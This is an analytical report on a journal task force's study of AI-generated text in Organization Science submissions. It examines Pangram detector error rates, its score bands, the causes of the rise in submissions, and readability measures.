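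Shan and colleagues found that neural detectors were better than simple style measures at recognising that AI had edited a text, but worse at distinguishing AI-edited text from AI-generated text. Pangram is a neural detector, and its results on reworded abstracts fit this pattern.

### Text that Pangram misses

Detectors also have to keep up with new language models. When Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 in May, it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human in the preceding weeks. It reported a threefold improvement over version 3.2 in detecting GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold improvement for Claude Opus 4.7.

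This supports the task force's view that its figures for early 2026 are, if anything, too low, though it is unclear by how much. The task force wrote that its version of Pangram came out after the most recent AI releases and gave Opus 4.6 as an example, but the model card for version 3.1 lists improvements only up to Opus 4.5. But the journal's data end in February, and authors may have written many of those manuscripts months earlier with older models, so the effect on this study is probably smaller than the May announcement might suggest.

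Independent results also show a higher false negative rate than Pangram reports. Pangram's model card says that version 3.1 missed 0.69% of the AI texts in RAID, a public collection of texts from many language models. Visokay and colleagues compared Pangram 4 with the free model on RAID. The free model caught 72% of the AI texts. Pangram 4 missed 4% of those texts and 36% of the rest, which implies that it missed about 13% overall. The two tests may have used different parts of RAID, which could explain some of the gap.

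Authors can also use rewriting tools that hide AI text from detectors.

### Correcting a share for errors

A researcher who knows both error rates can correct an observed share of AI texts. Let $p$ be the true share, $q$ the observed share, $a$ the false positive rate and $b$ the false negative rate. The detector flags the AI texts it doesn't miss, plus some of the human ones:

$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

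Solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

Suppose that Pangram flags 10% of a batch. With Pangram's false positive rate of 0.16% and the audit's worst false negative rate of 3.8%, the true share is

$$p = \frac{0.10-0.0016}{1-0.0016-0.038} = \frac{0.0984}{0.9604} \approx 10.2\%$$

The correction is tiny because both error rates are low. Other rates from this section give quite different answers for the same observed 10%:

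| Assumption | False positive rate | False negative rate | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's figure and the audit's worst case | 0.16% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Pangram 4's misses on RAID | 0.16% | 13% | 11.3% |
| All AI text is reworded, as in the 2013–15 abstracts | 0.16% | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| A 15% cutoff, as in the placebo period | 5.3% | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The third row applies if reworded text counts as AI text, since Pangram missed 35.6% of the older abstracts that Gemini had reworded. In the last row, about half of the observed 10% consists of false positives. This problem shrinks as AI text becomes more common. With the same error rates, an observed share of 50% corresponds to a true share of 49.2%.

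Detection errors distort the trend in AI text less than its level. If the error rates stay constant, the false positives are part of the baseline, and the observed share changes by $(1-a-b)$ times the change in the true share, so the detector slightly understates any increase. But the error rates could change. The detector will understate the increase further if new language models are harder to detect, and overstate it if human authors start to sound like chatbots.

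Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with error rates that vary by a page's language, length and type of site. The task force did not correct the shares it published.

### When the text belongs to one author

Even if people had written all 6,957 submissions without AI, a false positive rate of 0.16% would produce about 11 flags. That is too few to affect a five-year trend, but each flag could lead to a false accusation.

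The chance that a person wrote a flagged text also depends on how common AI text is. This chance is $a(1-p)/q$, which is 1.4%, or about 1 in 70, in the first example above. If 1% of the texts in a batch were AI-written, people would have written about 14% of the texts the same detector flagged. With the 15% cutoff and an observed share of 10%, they would have written about half of the flagged texts.

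A person's risk of being wrongly flagged at least once also grows with each text they submit. In the last admissions cycle before ChatGPT became widely available, Pangram labeled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed", but 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay. Scholars who submit several papers a year face the same problem, and it may be worse for those whose natural style scores high.

Even a correct flag can be unfair, because the flag alone does little to distinguish an author who had AI help with the wording from one who had AI write the whole abstract. Among the recent abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test, Pangram flagged 80% of those AI had reworded and 97% of those AI had written from the article. Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions also look at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation.

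Visokay and colleagues describe a case from October 2026. Days after the Caine Prize for African Writing announced its winner, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story as AI-generated. The organisers placed the story under review. Its author denies using AI, and the review had not concluded when Visokay and colleagues wrote their paper.

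## Estimating how much AI text is in the submissions

After ChatGPT's release, 42% of the journal's submissions had an abstract that scored 15% or more on Pangram, and by February 2026 more than half did. These figures depend on the task force's decisions to score abstracts instead of full manuscripts and to divide Pangram's continuous score into four bands, with cut-offs at 15%, 30% and 70%.

### The four bands

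Gartenberg and colleagues interpret each band as a different division of work between the author and the AI. The table gives their interpretation and the number of manuscripts in each band after ChatGPT's release. The task force did not calculate the shares, and those for the placebo period are the approximate ones from the previous section.

| AI band | The task force's interpretation | Manuscripts after ChatGPT | Share | Share before ChatGPT |
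|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | Little or no AI writing | 2,754 | 58.4% | 94.7% |
| 15–30% | "Collaborative" use, with the researcher doing most of the creative work | 771 | 16.4% | 4.8% |
| 30–70% | AI has substantially more control | 717 | 15.2% | 0.5% |
| 70% or more | Mostly AI-generated | 473 | 10.0% | 0% |

The post-ChatGPT counts add up to 4,715. The study's chart of readability by band includes only 4,386 abstracts from the same period, but the shares differ by less than one percentage point.

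The task force calls the cut-offs "judgment calls" and doesn't explain why it chose them. The headline figure, the share of post-ChatGPT submissions with AI text, depends heavily on this choice. It is 42% with a cut-off of 15%, 25% with 30%, and 10% with 70%.

The editorial shows how loosely a band corresponds to the way people worked. The four editors describe "considerable AI use" in producing it, and they revised the text extensively by hand. It scored 8.8%, which puts it in the band for little or no AI writing. That is a fair description of the prose, but not of how much the editors used AI.

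In the main text, the editors attribute the editorial's score to light AI copyediting, but in an endnote they attribute much of it to the AI-written definitions. If the endnote is right, an abstract with the same score may have little in common with the editorial.

### How the shares changed

The shares were flat before ChatGPT's release, with nearly all submissions in the lowest band. That band began to shrink immediately afterward, and the other three grew. The task force was most struck by the growth of the 70%+ band, which had been essentially empty.

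The average for the post-ChatGPT period is much lower than the latest monthly figure because it includes manuscripts from early 2023, when few authors used AI for their abstracts. If the share scoring 15% or more rose in a straight line from 5% in December 2022, it would have to reach about 78% by February 2026 to average 42%, or slightly less because later months had more submissions. A rapid early rise that then levelled off would give a lower endpoint. The task force published the monthly shares only as a chart and described the latest one only as a majority.

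Gartenberg and colleagues give a third figure in the online appendix, which reports the share of all 6,737 scored abstracts in each score band. About 31% scored 15% or more, but nearly a third of the 6,737 are from before ChatGPT. Any share quoted from the study therefore needs both its cut-off and its period.

These shares are not corrected for detection errors. The correction formula from the previous section lowers the post-ChatGPT share from 42% to 40%, using the placebo period's false positive rate of 5.3% and a false negative rate of 3.8%. Most of the false positives would be in the 15–30% band. If every abstract in the lowest band is human-written and the error rate has not changed, about 140 of the 771 abstracts in the 15–30% band are also human-written.

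But the false negative rate could be much higher than 3.8%. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018. The models reduced each abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract, which changes the text much more than proofreading does.

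The researchers then ran 400 rewrites per model through Pangram 3.3.2, along with 5,000 human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged one of the human abstracts. But it labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites "fully human-written", and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Across all 23 models, it missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences, which is the field closest to a management journal.

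With a false negative rate of 26.5%, the corrected share would be 53% instead of 40%. This only illustrates how large an undercount could be, because Muse-Glimmer came out after the journal's data ended and authors probably used some of the other models rarely. Nakajima and Mizuno also left out Anthropic's Claude models and tested a later version of Pangram, whose "fully human-written" label is not the same as a score below 15% in version 3.1. Still, their results give good reason to think the task force's shares are more likely too low than too high.

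### Abstracts compared with full manuscripts

An abstract might also contain a different share of AI text than the rest of the paper. An author could write a paper by hand and have ChatGPT condense it into an abstract, or generate most of a paper but carefully write the abstract by hand because editors read it first.

To check, the task force scored the full text of 230 manuscripts (231 according to one of its charts). It deliberately included many with high-scoring abstracts and added others for comparison:

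| Abstract score | Manuscripts in the test | Mean abstract score | Share of the test | Share of all submissions after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 104 | 0.123 | 45% | 75% |
| 30–70% | 49 | 0.467 | 21% | 15% |
| 70% or more | 77 | 0.955 | 33% | 10% |

The task force split each manuscript into introduction, theory, methods, results, discussion and conclusion, and scored each section separately. When the abstract scored above 70%, all six sections had elevated scores. The introduction, theory, discussion and conclusion scored highest, but the methods and results also contained a meaningful amount of AI text. A high-scoring abstract is therefore good evidence that AI shaped much of the paper.

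A low-scoring abstract is weaker evidence that people wrote the rest of the manuscript. Gartenberg and colleagues report "high levels of AI usage throughout" even in manuscripts with low and medium abstract scores, again mostly in the sections with more prose. Some papers with low-scoring abstracts had high-scoring bodies, and some with high-scoring abstracts had much lower-scoring bodies.

These two mismatches bias the estimate in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out. Since ChatGPT's release, the journal has received 3,525 manuscripts with abstracts below 30% and 473 with abstracts at 70% or more. If a fifth of the low-scoring group had bodies full of AI text, those papers would number about 705, more than all the papers at 70% or more. The abstract-based share therefore probably underestimates the share of papers that contain substantial AI text anywhere.

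The test can't show how much too low. High-scoring abstracts make up a third of the test but only a tenth of submissions, so the test's overall average would exaggerate AI use at the journal. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI wrote much of the body in 20% of the low group, 60% of the medium group and 90% of the high group. In the test, 52% of manuscripts would have such a body. For the journal as a whole, the figure would be

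$$0.75 \times 20\% + 0.15 \times 60\% + 0.10 \times 90\% = 33\%$$

Researchers often oversample a rare group and then weight the results like this. This requires a published rate for each group and manuscripts chosen at random within each group. The task force published charts instead of rates and described its sample as "strategically" chosen.

The low group also seems unusual. Its abstracts scored 0.123 on average, compared with an estimated average of only about 0.06 for all abstracts below 30% after ChatGPT. (The task force did not calculate this estimate, which assumes that the test's medium and high groups are typical of their bands.) The gap would make sense if about half of the 104 manuscripts came from the 15–30% band, which supplies only 22% of all abstracts below 30%. The test would then provide little evidence about papers with abstracts below 15%, although these are the majority,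 and it could overstate how much AI text low-scoring papers contain.

The task force also doesn't report a placebo test for full texts, which would show how methods or theory sections written before ChatGPT score. Some of the text flagged as AI in the bodies of low-scoring papers could therefore be false positives. The body score in the scatterplot also appears to be a simple average of the six sections, so a short conclusion counts as much as a long theory section.

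The task force concludes that abstracts are a reasonable proxy "in aggregate" but not for any specific manuscript. That seems right for the trend, since a shift this large is unlikely to be confined to abstracts. There is much weaker evidence that the share of AI text in abstracts matches the share in full manuscripts.

### The dispute over the middle bands

Almost a third of post-ChatGPT submissions (1,488) have abstracts that score between 15% and 70%. The task force interprets scores below 30% as collaboration and scores above 30% as a loss of human control. But a score in this range could also mean that AI heavily edited a human draft, or that AI generated part of the abstract and a person wrote the rest.

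In *In defense of more and better AI* (2026), Jana Thiel, an associate professor at EDHEC Business School, disputes the task force's interpretation of the 30–70% band. She shares the editors' concern about low-quality submissions but sees no clear basis for the idea that authors begin to give up intellectual ownership at 30%. She argues that an author can work out the argument and have AI "type out the prose". She conjectures that the band contains a fair number of genuine contributions, especially from non-native speakers who use AI to put complex ideas into English faster. She also suspects that the sharp divide the task force sees at 30% is partly an artefact of the cutoff it chose.

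The appendix gives Thiel's conjecture some support. Teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries were 3.9 percentage points more likely than other teams to have an abstract in the 30–70% band, after adjustment for quarter, editor and previous submissions to the journal. They were no more likely to have one in the 15–30% band. However, they were also 4.2 points more likely to have one in the 70%+ band, so the difference isn't limited to the 30–70% band. The results also don't show whether the ideas in these papers were the teams' own.

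The task force addressed the choice of cut-offs in April, a month before Thiel's article, writing that "different categorizations produce similar findings". The endnote to this sentence is about non-native writers and gives no results for other cut-offs. The appendix has no table of such results, but it includes some regressions with the continuous score, which needs no cut-offs. The claim is plausible for the trend, because AI text would increase after ChatGPT with almost any cut-off.

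But other cut-offs can't resolve Thiel's main objection, which is about what the authors did. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* explains the problem with two hypothetical researchers. One has a language model construct an argument and accepts it without scrutiny. The other develops the same argument in a long, critical exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up and get identical wording, so no detector could tell the two texts apart, however many bands it had.

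Some evidence also comes from texts whose history is known. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had 99 people write in an editor that recorded every change, every request to an AI and every response. After they removed texts with large pasted passages, 362 remained, about a quarter of them written without AI. They measured detectors with the F1 score, which combines the share of AI texts a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

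Pangram scored 0.93 at identifying documents in which AI had produced at least half of the words, and 0.85 at identifying individual AI sentences. When the researchers treated language polishing as acceptable and counted only AI sentences that came from other kinds of request, Pangram's score dropped to 0.25. It recognised AI wording well but could not identify what the writer had asked the AI to do, and the task force's labels for the middle bands depend on that distinction.

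The amount of AI editing may not determine the score either. To build OpAI-Bench, a collection of progressively edited texts, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI edit documents, including 3,762 scientific abstracts, in eight steps until it had changed every sentence. Partly edited versions were often harder to detect than either the human original or the heavily edited text. Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector, flagged 15.9% of abstracts after AI had polished 15% of the sentences, but only 7.8% after AI had paraphrased 25%. It also flagged 17.5% of the untouched originals, so it is a much worse detector than Pangram, and the kind of edit changed along with the amount. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an abstract that scores 50% contains more AI editing than one that scores 25%.

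On balance, Thiel is right that the 30–70% band doesn't measure intellectual ownership. Pangram flags most human-written abstracts that AI has reworded, so an author whose ideas are entirely their own can easily score above 30%. The band is better described as abstracts whose wording AI probably influenced a good deal. The 15–30% band is even more doubtful because it mixes lightly AI-edited abstracts with false positives, and the task force doesn't know enough about these authors' habits to justify the label "collaborative".

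### What a better design would add

A random sample of full manuscripts would help most, and it needn't cost more than the test the task force ran. With 230 manuscripts drawn at random from a recent period, the estimated share with substantial AI text would have a margin of error of at most about 6.5 percentage points. The journal could instead keep its three groups, choose manuscripts at random within each and weight the results. Either way, it should also score some full texts from before ChatGPT to estimate the false positive rate for each section of a paper.

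For the middle bands, the journal would need papers with known drafting histories. It could ask volunteers for their drafts, prompts and chat logs, score the finished abstracts, and see which ways of working lead to a score of 20% or 50%. Authors who used AI for everything would probably be less willing to share their files, so the journal couldn't use the volunteers to estimate how common each way of working is. It could also commission texts, as Dycke and colleagues did. But their participants mostly wrote short essays in sessions of about 90 minutes, while a management paper can take years.

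A second detector would show how much the estimated shares depend on Pangram. Karr and colleagues also ran their abstracts through GPTZero, another commercial detector. At a cut-off of 0.5, GPTZero flagged 8.9% of the published abstracts from 2023–25, compared with 14.9% for Pangram. Both flagged chemistry least and theology and political science most, so they agreed much more closely on which fields had more AI text than on how much there was. They agreed only moderately on individual texts, including the AI-written versions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

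The second tool could also be a different kind of detector. Shan and colleagues found that combining simple style measures with a neural detector made AI-edited text substantially easier to recognise. The journal could calculate the style measures on its own computers, without sending confidential manuscripts to another company.

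## Whether AI text explains the rise in submissions

The task force attributed a 42% rise in submissions to Organization Science after ChatGPT's release mainly to AI use, rather than to growth in the field or an improvement in the journal's reputation. The increase is real, though its size depends on which months are compared. The evidence that AI caused it is weaker, because counting manuscripts with AI text doesn't show how many of them authors would have submitted without AI.

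### Where the 42% comes from

Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions from January 2022 to November 2023 with those from January 2024 to November 2025. Both periods last 23 months and cover the same calendar months, so seasonal swings should mostly cancel out. The first period also starts after the peak of the pandemic, which had raised submissions by 20%.

Twelve of the 23 months in the first window came after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although the task force describes that window as "before ChatGPT".

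Splitting the data at the release date gives a smaller increase. The task force doesn't report this comparison, but its counts allow it. Of the 6,957 submissions, 4,715 arrived after the release, which leaves 2,242 from before:

$$\frac{2{,}242}{23\text{ months}} \approx 97.5 \text{ a month} \qquad \frac{4{,}715}{39\text{ months}} \approx 120.9 \text{ a month}$$

That is a rise of 24%. It is lower than 42% because the average after the release includes 2023, when submissions had apparently not yet started to grow. The monthly figures appear only in a chart, but they can be roughly estimated from the totals. If submissions in 2022 arrived at the average pre-ChatGPT rate, and the four later months outside both windows were typical of 2024 and 2025, the journal received about 92 manuscripts a month in the first year after ChatGPT and about 134 a month in 2024–25.

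If so, including that first year in the baseline made little difference. Submissions in 2024–25 were about 37% higher than in the months before ChatGPT's release. The 42% is a fair measure of how much submissions rose from 2024 onwards, but it doesn't measure the change at ChatGPT's release.

The task force reports that submissions with little or no AI text began to fall immediately after the release. If total submissions were flat during that year, AI text at first mostly replaced human text in papers the journal would have received anyway.

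Some press coverage confused the growth in submissions with the growth in AI use. Rediff reported that the use of AI in submissions had "jumped up 42 per cent", although the same article later quotes the correct statement that submission volume rose 42%. AI use grew far more than that, from about five manuscripts a month with abstracts scoring 15% or more before ChatGPT's release to about 50 a month afterwards. By coincidence, such manuscripts also make up 42% of all submissions since the release.

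### Counting manuscripts by AI band

The task force's main argument for AI as the cause is that submissions in the lowest AI band fell while those in the other three rose. The table shows the change in manuscripts per month. It is calculated from the task force's counts and the approximate band shares for the placebo period:

| AI band | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
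| 0–15% | 92.3 | 70.6 | −21.7 |
| 15–30% | 4.7 | 19.8 | +15.1 |
| 30–70% | 0.5 | 18.4 | +17.9 |
| 70% or more | 0 | 12.1 | +12.1 |
| All | 97.5 | 120.9 | +23.4 |

The three upper bands together grew by about 45 manuscripts a month, nearly twice the total increase. This explains how the blog post *time for slow philosophy* could report that "over 100%" of the increase came from AI-generated content.

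A figure above 100% is a sign that the upper bands include papers that would have been submitted anyway. An author who would have submitted a paper in their own words in 2022 may have a chatbot reword it before submitting it in 2025. This moves the manuscript from the lowest band to a higher one without adding to the total.

The number of papers that exist because of AI depends on how many the journal would have received without it. If submissions would have grown by 10% anyway, to about 107 a month, AI would account for about 14 of the 23 extra manuscripts, or 58%. If they would have grown by 24% anyway, AI would account for none. The band counts could be the same in both cases.

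The error can also go the other way. Someone who uses AI to clean data and write code may finish more papers but still write every sentence by hand. Pangram would put those extra papers in the lowest band.

The task force mentions other possible reasons for the growth, including cleared backlogs, more productive scholars and the journal's reputation. It also writes that submissions were already climbing before ChatGPT, but it doesn't subtract that trend from the later growth. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate by Knight, from a different series of submissions, that annual growth rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 59% afterwards. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of the later growth to AI, even though much of it might have happened anyway.

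The journal could improve on the band counts by using its records of how often authors submitted papers over the past 15 years. It could check whether authors whose abstracts now contain AI text submit more often than they used to. It could also separate returning authors from new ones. If most of the growth came from new authors with high-scoring abstracts, the case that AI explains the rise would be stronger, though some of these authors might have found the journal without AI.

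Manuscripts in the 70%+ band can explain at most about half of the growth in submissions, although Gartenberg and colleagues write in their introduction that "heavily AI-generated" submissions account for nearly all of it. At the rate before ChatGPT, the journal would have received about 3,802 manuscripts in the following 39 months, and it received 913 more than that. The 70%+ band contains 473 manuscripts, which is 52% of the increase even if none of them would exist without AI.

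Adding the 717 manuscripts in the 30–70% band brings the total to 1,190, which is more than enough to account for the rise in submissions. But many abstracts in that band could be human drafts that AI reworded, and those papers are the most likely to have been written even without AI.

### The UT Dallas test

The task force also asked why authors might use AI to submit more papers. It suspected that rewards for publication counts at some universities were one reason. Universities rarely disclose these rewards, so the task force looked for evidence of them in how schools reacted when the University of Texas at Dallas introduced its 24-journal ranking in 2005.

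The test has three steps:

1. For each school, the task force compared average annual publications in the 24 journals in 1990–2004 and 2005–2020. Schools with an above-median increase became "UTD Responders".
2. It matched 48 responders with 48 other schools that had published about as much before 2005.
3. It compared how the two groups' monthly submissions to Organization Science changed after ChatGPT.

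The regression for the third step is

$$Y_{s,t} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \beta\,(\text{Responder}_s \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{s,t}$$

where $Y_{s,t}$ is the number of submissions from school $s$ in month $t$. The fixed effects $\alpha_s$ and $\gamma_t$ remove permanent differences between schools and monthly changes that affected all of them. $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 from November 2022 onwards. The coefficient $\beta$ then measures how much more submissions rose at responder schools than at the others.

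The task force ran the regression for all submissions and for each AI band, and repeated it without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. Standard errors are in brackets:

| Submissions per school per month | All 96 schools | Without mainland China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.101 (0.040) | 0.067 (0.036) |
| 0–15% AI | −0.005 (0.029) | −0.009 (0.027) |
| 15–30% AI | 0.060 (0.016) | 0.048 (0.015) |
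| 30–70% AI | 0.032 (0.010) | 0.024 (0.009) |
| 70% or more AI | 0.014 (0.008) | 0.007 (0.006) |

An effect of 0.101 submissions a month is about 1.2 extra submissions per school per year. Nearly all of the difference is in manuscripts with some AI text, which supports the idea that schools focused on journal lists have used AI to submit more. False positives are an unlikely explanation. Submissions in the lowest band did not rise more at responder schools, so there were no extra human-written papers for Pangram to flag by mistake.

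However, the 15–30% band accounts for 0.060 of the 0.101, or 59%. The 70%+ band accounts for only 14%, and its estimate is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, that estimate is not significant even at the 10% level.

The task force's results support the claim that these schools produced more papers with light AI text. Most of the effect comes from use that the task force itself labels "collaborative." The results do not support its conclusion that "heavy reliance on AI writing" in particular appears to reflect authors' response to incentives. The 70%+ band accounts for 27% of the growth in AI-scored manuscripts across the journal but only 13% of the corresponding effect in this test, so something other than the difference between these two groups of schools must explain most of the heavy use.

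The effect is also small compared with the journal's growth. An extra 0.101 submissions a month at each of the 48 responder schools adds up to about five a month, or a fifth of the overall rise of 23. In the 70%+ band, the effect is less than one manuscript a month, out of a rise of 12. Incentives could still explain more of the growth than these figures suggest, because the other 48 schools may reward publications too, and the regression measures only the difference between the groups.

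A few schools seem to have had a large influence. The main regression has 6,048 observations, or 63 months for each of the 96 schools, which is one month more than the study's stated period. The second has 5,796, so it excludes only four schools, yet the overall effect drops by a third. If all four were responders, their submissions rose by about 0.48 a month relative to the comparison group, seven times as much as at the remaining responders.

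It is also unclear how well the test measures incentives. A school might have published more after 2005 because it hired more researchers or received more money, and a school that was growing then may still be growing now. A school that put heavy pressure on its staff to publish, but didn't publish much more as a result, would not count as a responder. The most useful check would be whether submissions from the two groups moved in parallel between January 2021 and ChatGPT's release, but the task force doesn't report this.

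The four editors call their measure "noisy" and ask for more rigorous work. In their later essay for Organization Science, they say that the analysis "is not perfect" and that responder schools submitted more papers to the 24 journals after 2005. But the editorial's classification uses publications, which depend on editors' decisions as well as authors' efforts.

### Whether authors write more after adopting AI

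A more direct approach is to follow the same authors over time. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on three preprint servers, where researchers share papers before journals publish them. To identify AI-like wording, they learned the typical word patterns of human abstracts and of versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They dated an author's adoption of AI to the first paper with such wording, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

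Output rose 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The task force cites this study as finding a 36% increase across all three servers, but that figure is only for arXiv. SSRN is the closest match to a management journal, so the task force understated the most relevant result.

An effect of that size could explain the journal's growth. If 40% of authors adopted AI and each submitted 60% more papers, total submissions would rise by 24%. The 40% is an illustration, because nobody knows how many of the journal's authors have adopted AI. The 60% may not apply to journal submissions either, because posting a preprint is easier than preparing a paper for a selective journal.

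The estimate may also be too high. This method can detect adoption only when an author posts a paper, so an author who is starting a productive period is likely to be classified as an adopter at that point. The estimate would then count papers that were already under way as an effect of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity and that they have not established causation.

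The gains differed between groups of authors. Output rose by 43.0% on arXiv and almost 90% on the other two servers for scholars with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and by 23.7% to 46.2% for scholars with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This pattern makes sense if AI mainly saves time on writing in English. Productive periods alone explain it less well, unless they happened to be more common among Asian authors who adopted AI.

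### Estimates from word frequencies

Other researchers have estimated the amount of AI text without classifying individual papers. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, studied 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They treated the words in a large collection as a mixture of two sources:

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{AI}}$$

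Here $P$ stands for how often words occur, and $\alpha$ is the share of sentences that AI substantially modified, beyond spelling and grammar. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 11 of every 1,000 AI-modified ones. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in new abstracts, then $\alpha$ is 20%. The actual method combines evidence from many words.

By September 2024, the estimated share in abstracts had reached 22.5% in computer science, 18.0% in electrical engineering, 8.9% in journals of the Nature portfolio and 7.7% in mathematics. In November 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, the estimates were between 2.4% and 3.4%, which gives an idea of the method's error. These are shares of sentences, so they aren't directly comparable with the task force's shares of manuscripts, but they show the same kind of increase, and the method behind them is quite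 unlike Pangram's.

Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched biomedical abstracts for "excess vocabulary", meaning words that language models overuse. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) cites a figure, probably from their work, that about 14% of the 1.5 million abstracts indexed in the PubMed database in 2024 contained such words. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a similar level in one medical journal, JAMA Network Open. A detector flagged 11.2% of its publications as of March 2025, compared with monthly rates of 0% to 2.2% before generative AI became popular.

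None of these estimates show whether AI produced additional papers. Liang and colleagues come closest. They estimated that AI had modified 22.9% of sentences in computer science abstracts whose first authors posted at least three preprints in a year, and 20.0% where first authors posted two or fewer. The gap is small, and prolific authors may use AI more because they have more reason to save time.

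Some evidence suggests that authors mostly use AI to edit. *GPT Editors, Not Authors* (DeHaan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 2,408 arXiv papers from 2023 to 2025. If authors often had AI generate just one part, AI-typical words should cluster in that part. The researchers found no such clustering and concluded that authors who use AI generally apply it to the whole text. Their method can't distinguish a fully edited paper from a fully generated one, so it doesn't rule out that many papers were generated. But if most of these texts were edited, many of the papers would probably exist without AI.

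### What happened at other journals

Growth at other journals makes it unlikely that Organization Science's new editor or reputation was the main cause of its rise in submissions. Dahl, who runs the journal's submission system, ScholarOne, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that decisions on submissions across the platform rose 43% between 2022 and 2025. The journal's 42% rise therefore looks fairly ordinary. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were 33% higher than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before.

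Submissions grew by 81% at journals that received fewer than 15 a quarter, compared with 20% at those that received more than 1,500. Dahl writes that the faster growth at small journals could reflect low-effort AI papers aimed at journals with little capacity to screen them, or legitimate growth in research that favours accessible journals. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

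Submissions to management journals have grown quickly too. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) reports that submissions to Management Science rose 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025, and that submissions to Organization Science and another leading journal grew roughly 50% between 2022 and 2025. An editor quoted in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) thought AI had probably contributed to the substantial growth at the American Statistical Association's journals, but the panel of editors found no common causal pattern. Gault (2026) reported that the preprint server arXiv began to limit submissions in October 2026 after they had doubled in two years.

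The task force describes its work as the first comprehensive study of a journal's full submissions, but an earlier large study had also measured AI text in submissions. *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that the American Association for Cancer Research had already run Pangram on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten of its journals between 2021 and 2024. The association also found a rise in AI text after ChatGPT's release, and fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required them to.

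The task force also cites the NeurIPS conference, where submissions rose 75% between 2023 and 2025. This is a poor comparison because machine learning has boomed. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026, *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*) notes that AI researchers have many new questions to study as well as new tools, and that submissions to ICLR, another large conference, were growing rapidly well before AI coding agents appeared.

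Economics is the best counterexample. Goldsmith-Pinkham ran Pangram on working papers and found at least one AI-generated passage of about 300 words in almost half of those on arXiv and about a quarter of those from the National Bureau of Economic Research, up from almost none in 2022. Yet when he counted economics papers in June 2026, he found little sign of a boom and wrote that AI was visible "everywhere except in the submission statistics". By September, the number of working papers was growing substantially, but the data he had obtained on journal and conference submissions still showed a less dramatic change.

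AI text can therefore spread through a field well before the number of papers rises sharply, as it seems to have done at Organization Science in 2023. Goldsmith-Pinkham suspects that submission fees help hold numbers down in economics. The task force suggests that journals consider charging fees, with higher fees for authors who have several papers under review at once.

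## Measuring changes in writing quality

Abstracts submitted to Organization Science became much harder to read after ChatGPT's release, at least by the formula the task force relied on most. The formula uses only counts of words, sentences and syllables, so Pangram's errors can't have caused the decline in readability. It is less clear how much of the decline is due to AI text, and whether such a formula measures the quality of academic writing.

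### The nine measures

Gartenberg and colleagues define nine measures in their online appendix. The first four estimate how hard a text is to read, and the other five count features of style:

| Measure | Calculation | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words) | Higher |
| Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level | 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59 | Lower |
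| Gunning Fog Index | 0.4 × [(words ÷ sentences) + 100 × (complex words ÷ words)], where complex words have three or more syllables, not counting common endings such as "-ing" | Lower |
| SMOG Index | 1.043 × √(words of three or more syllables × 30 ÷ sentences) + 3.1291 | Lower |
| Nominalization | Nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "conceptualization", per sentence | Lower |
| Passive voice | Share of sentences with a passive verb | Lower |
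| Jargon | Percentage of words on a list of more than 70 terms, such as "synergy", "paradigm" and "utilize" | Lower |
| Hedging | Expressions such as "might", "somewhat" and "we suggest" per sentence | Lower |
| Specificity | Points for numbers, statistics, methods, sample sizes and theory words, minus points for vague words such as "various" | Higher |

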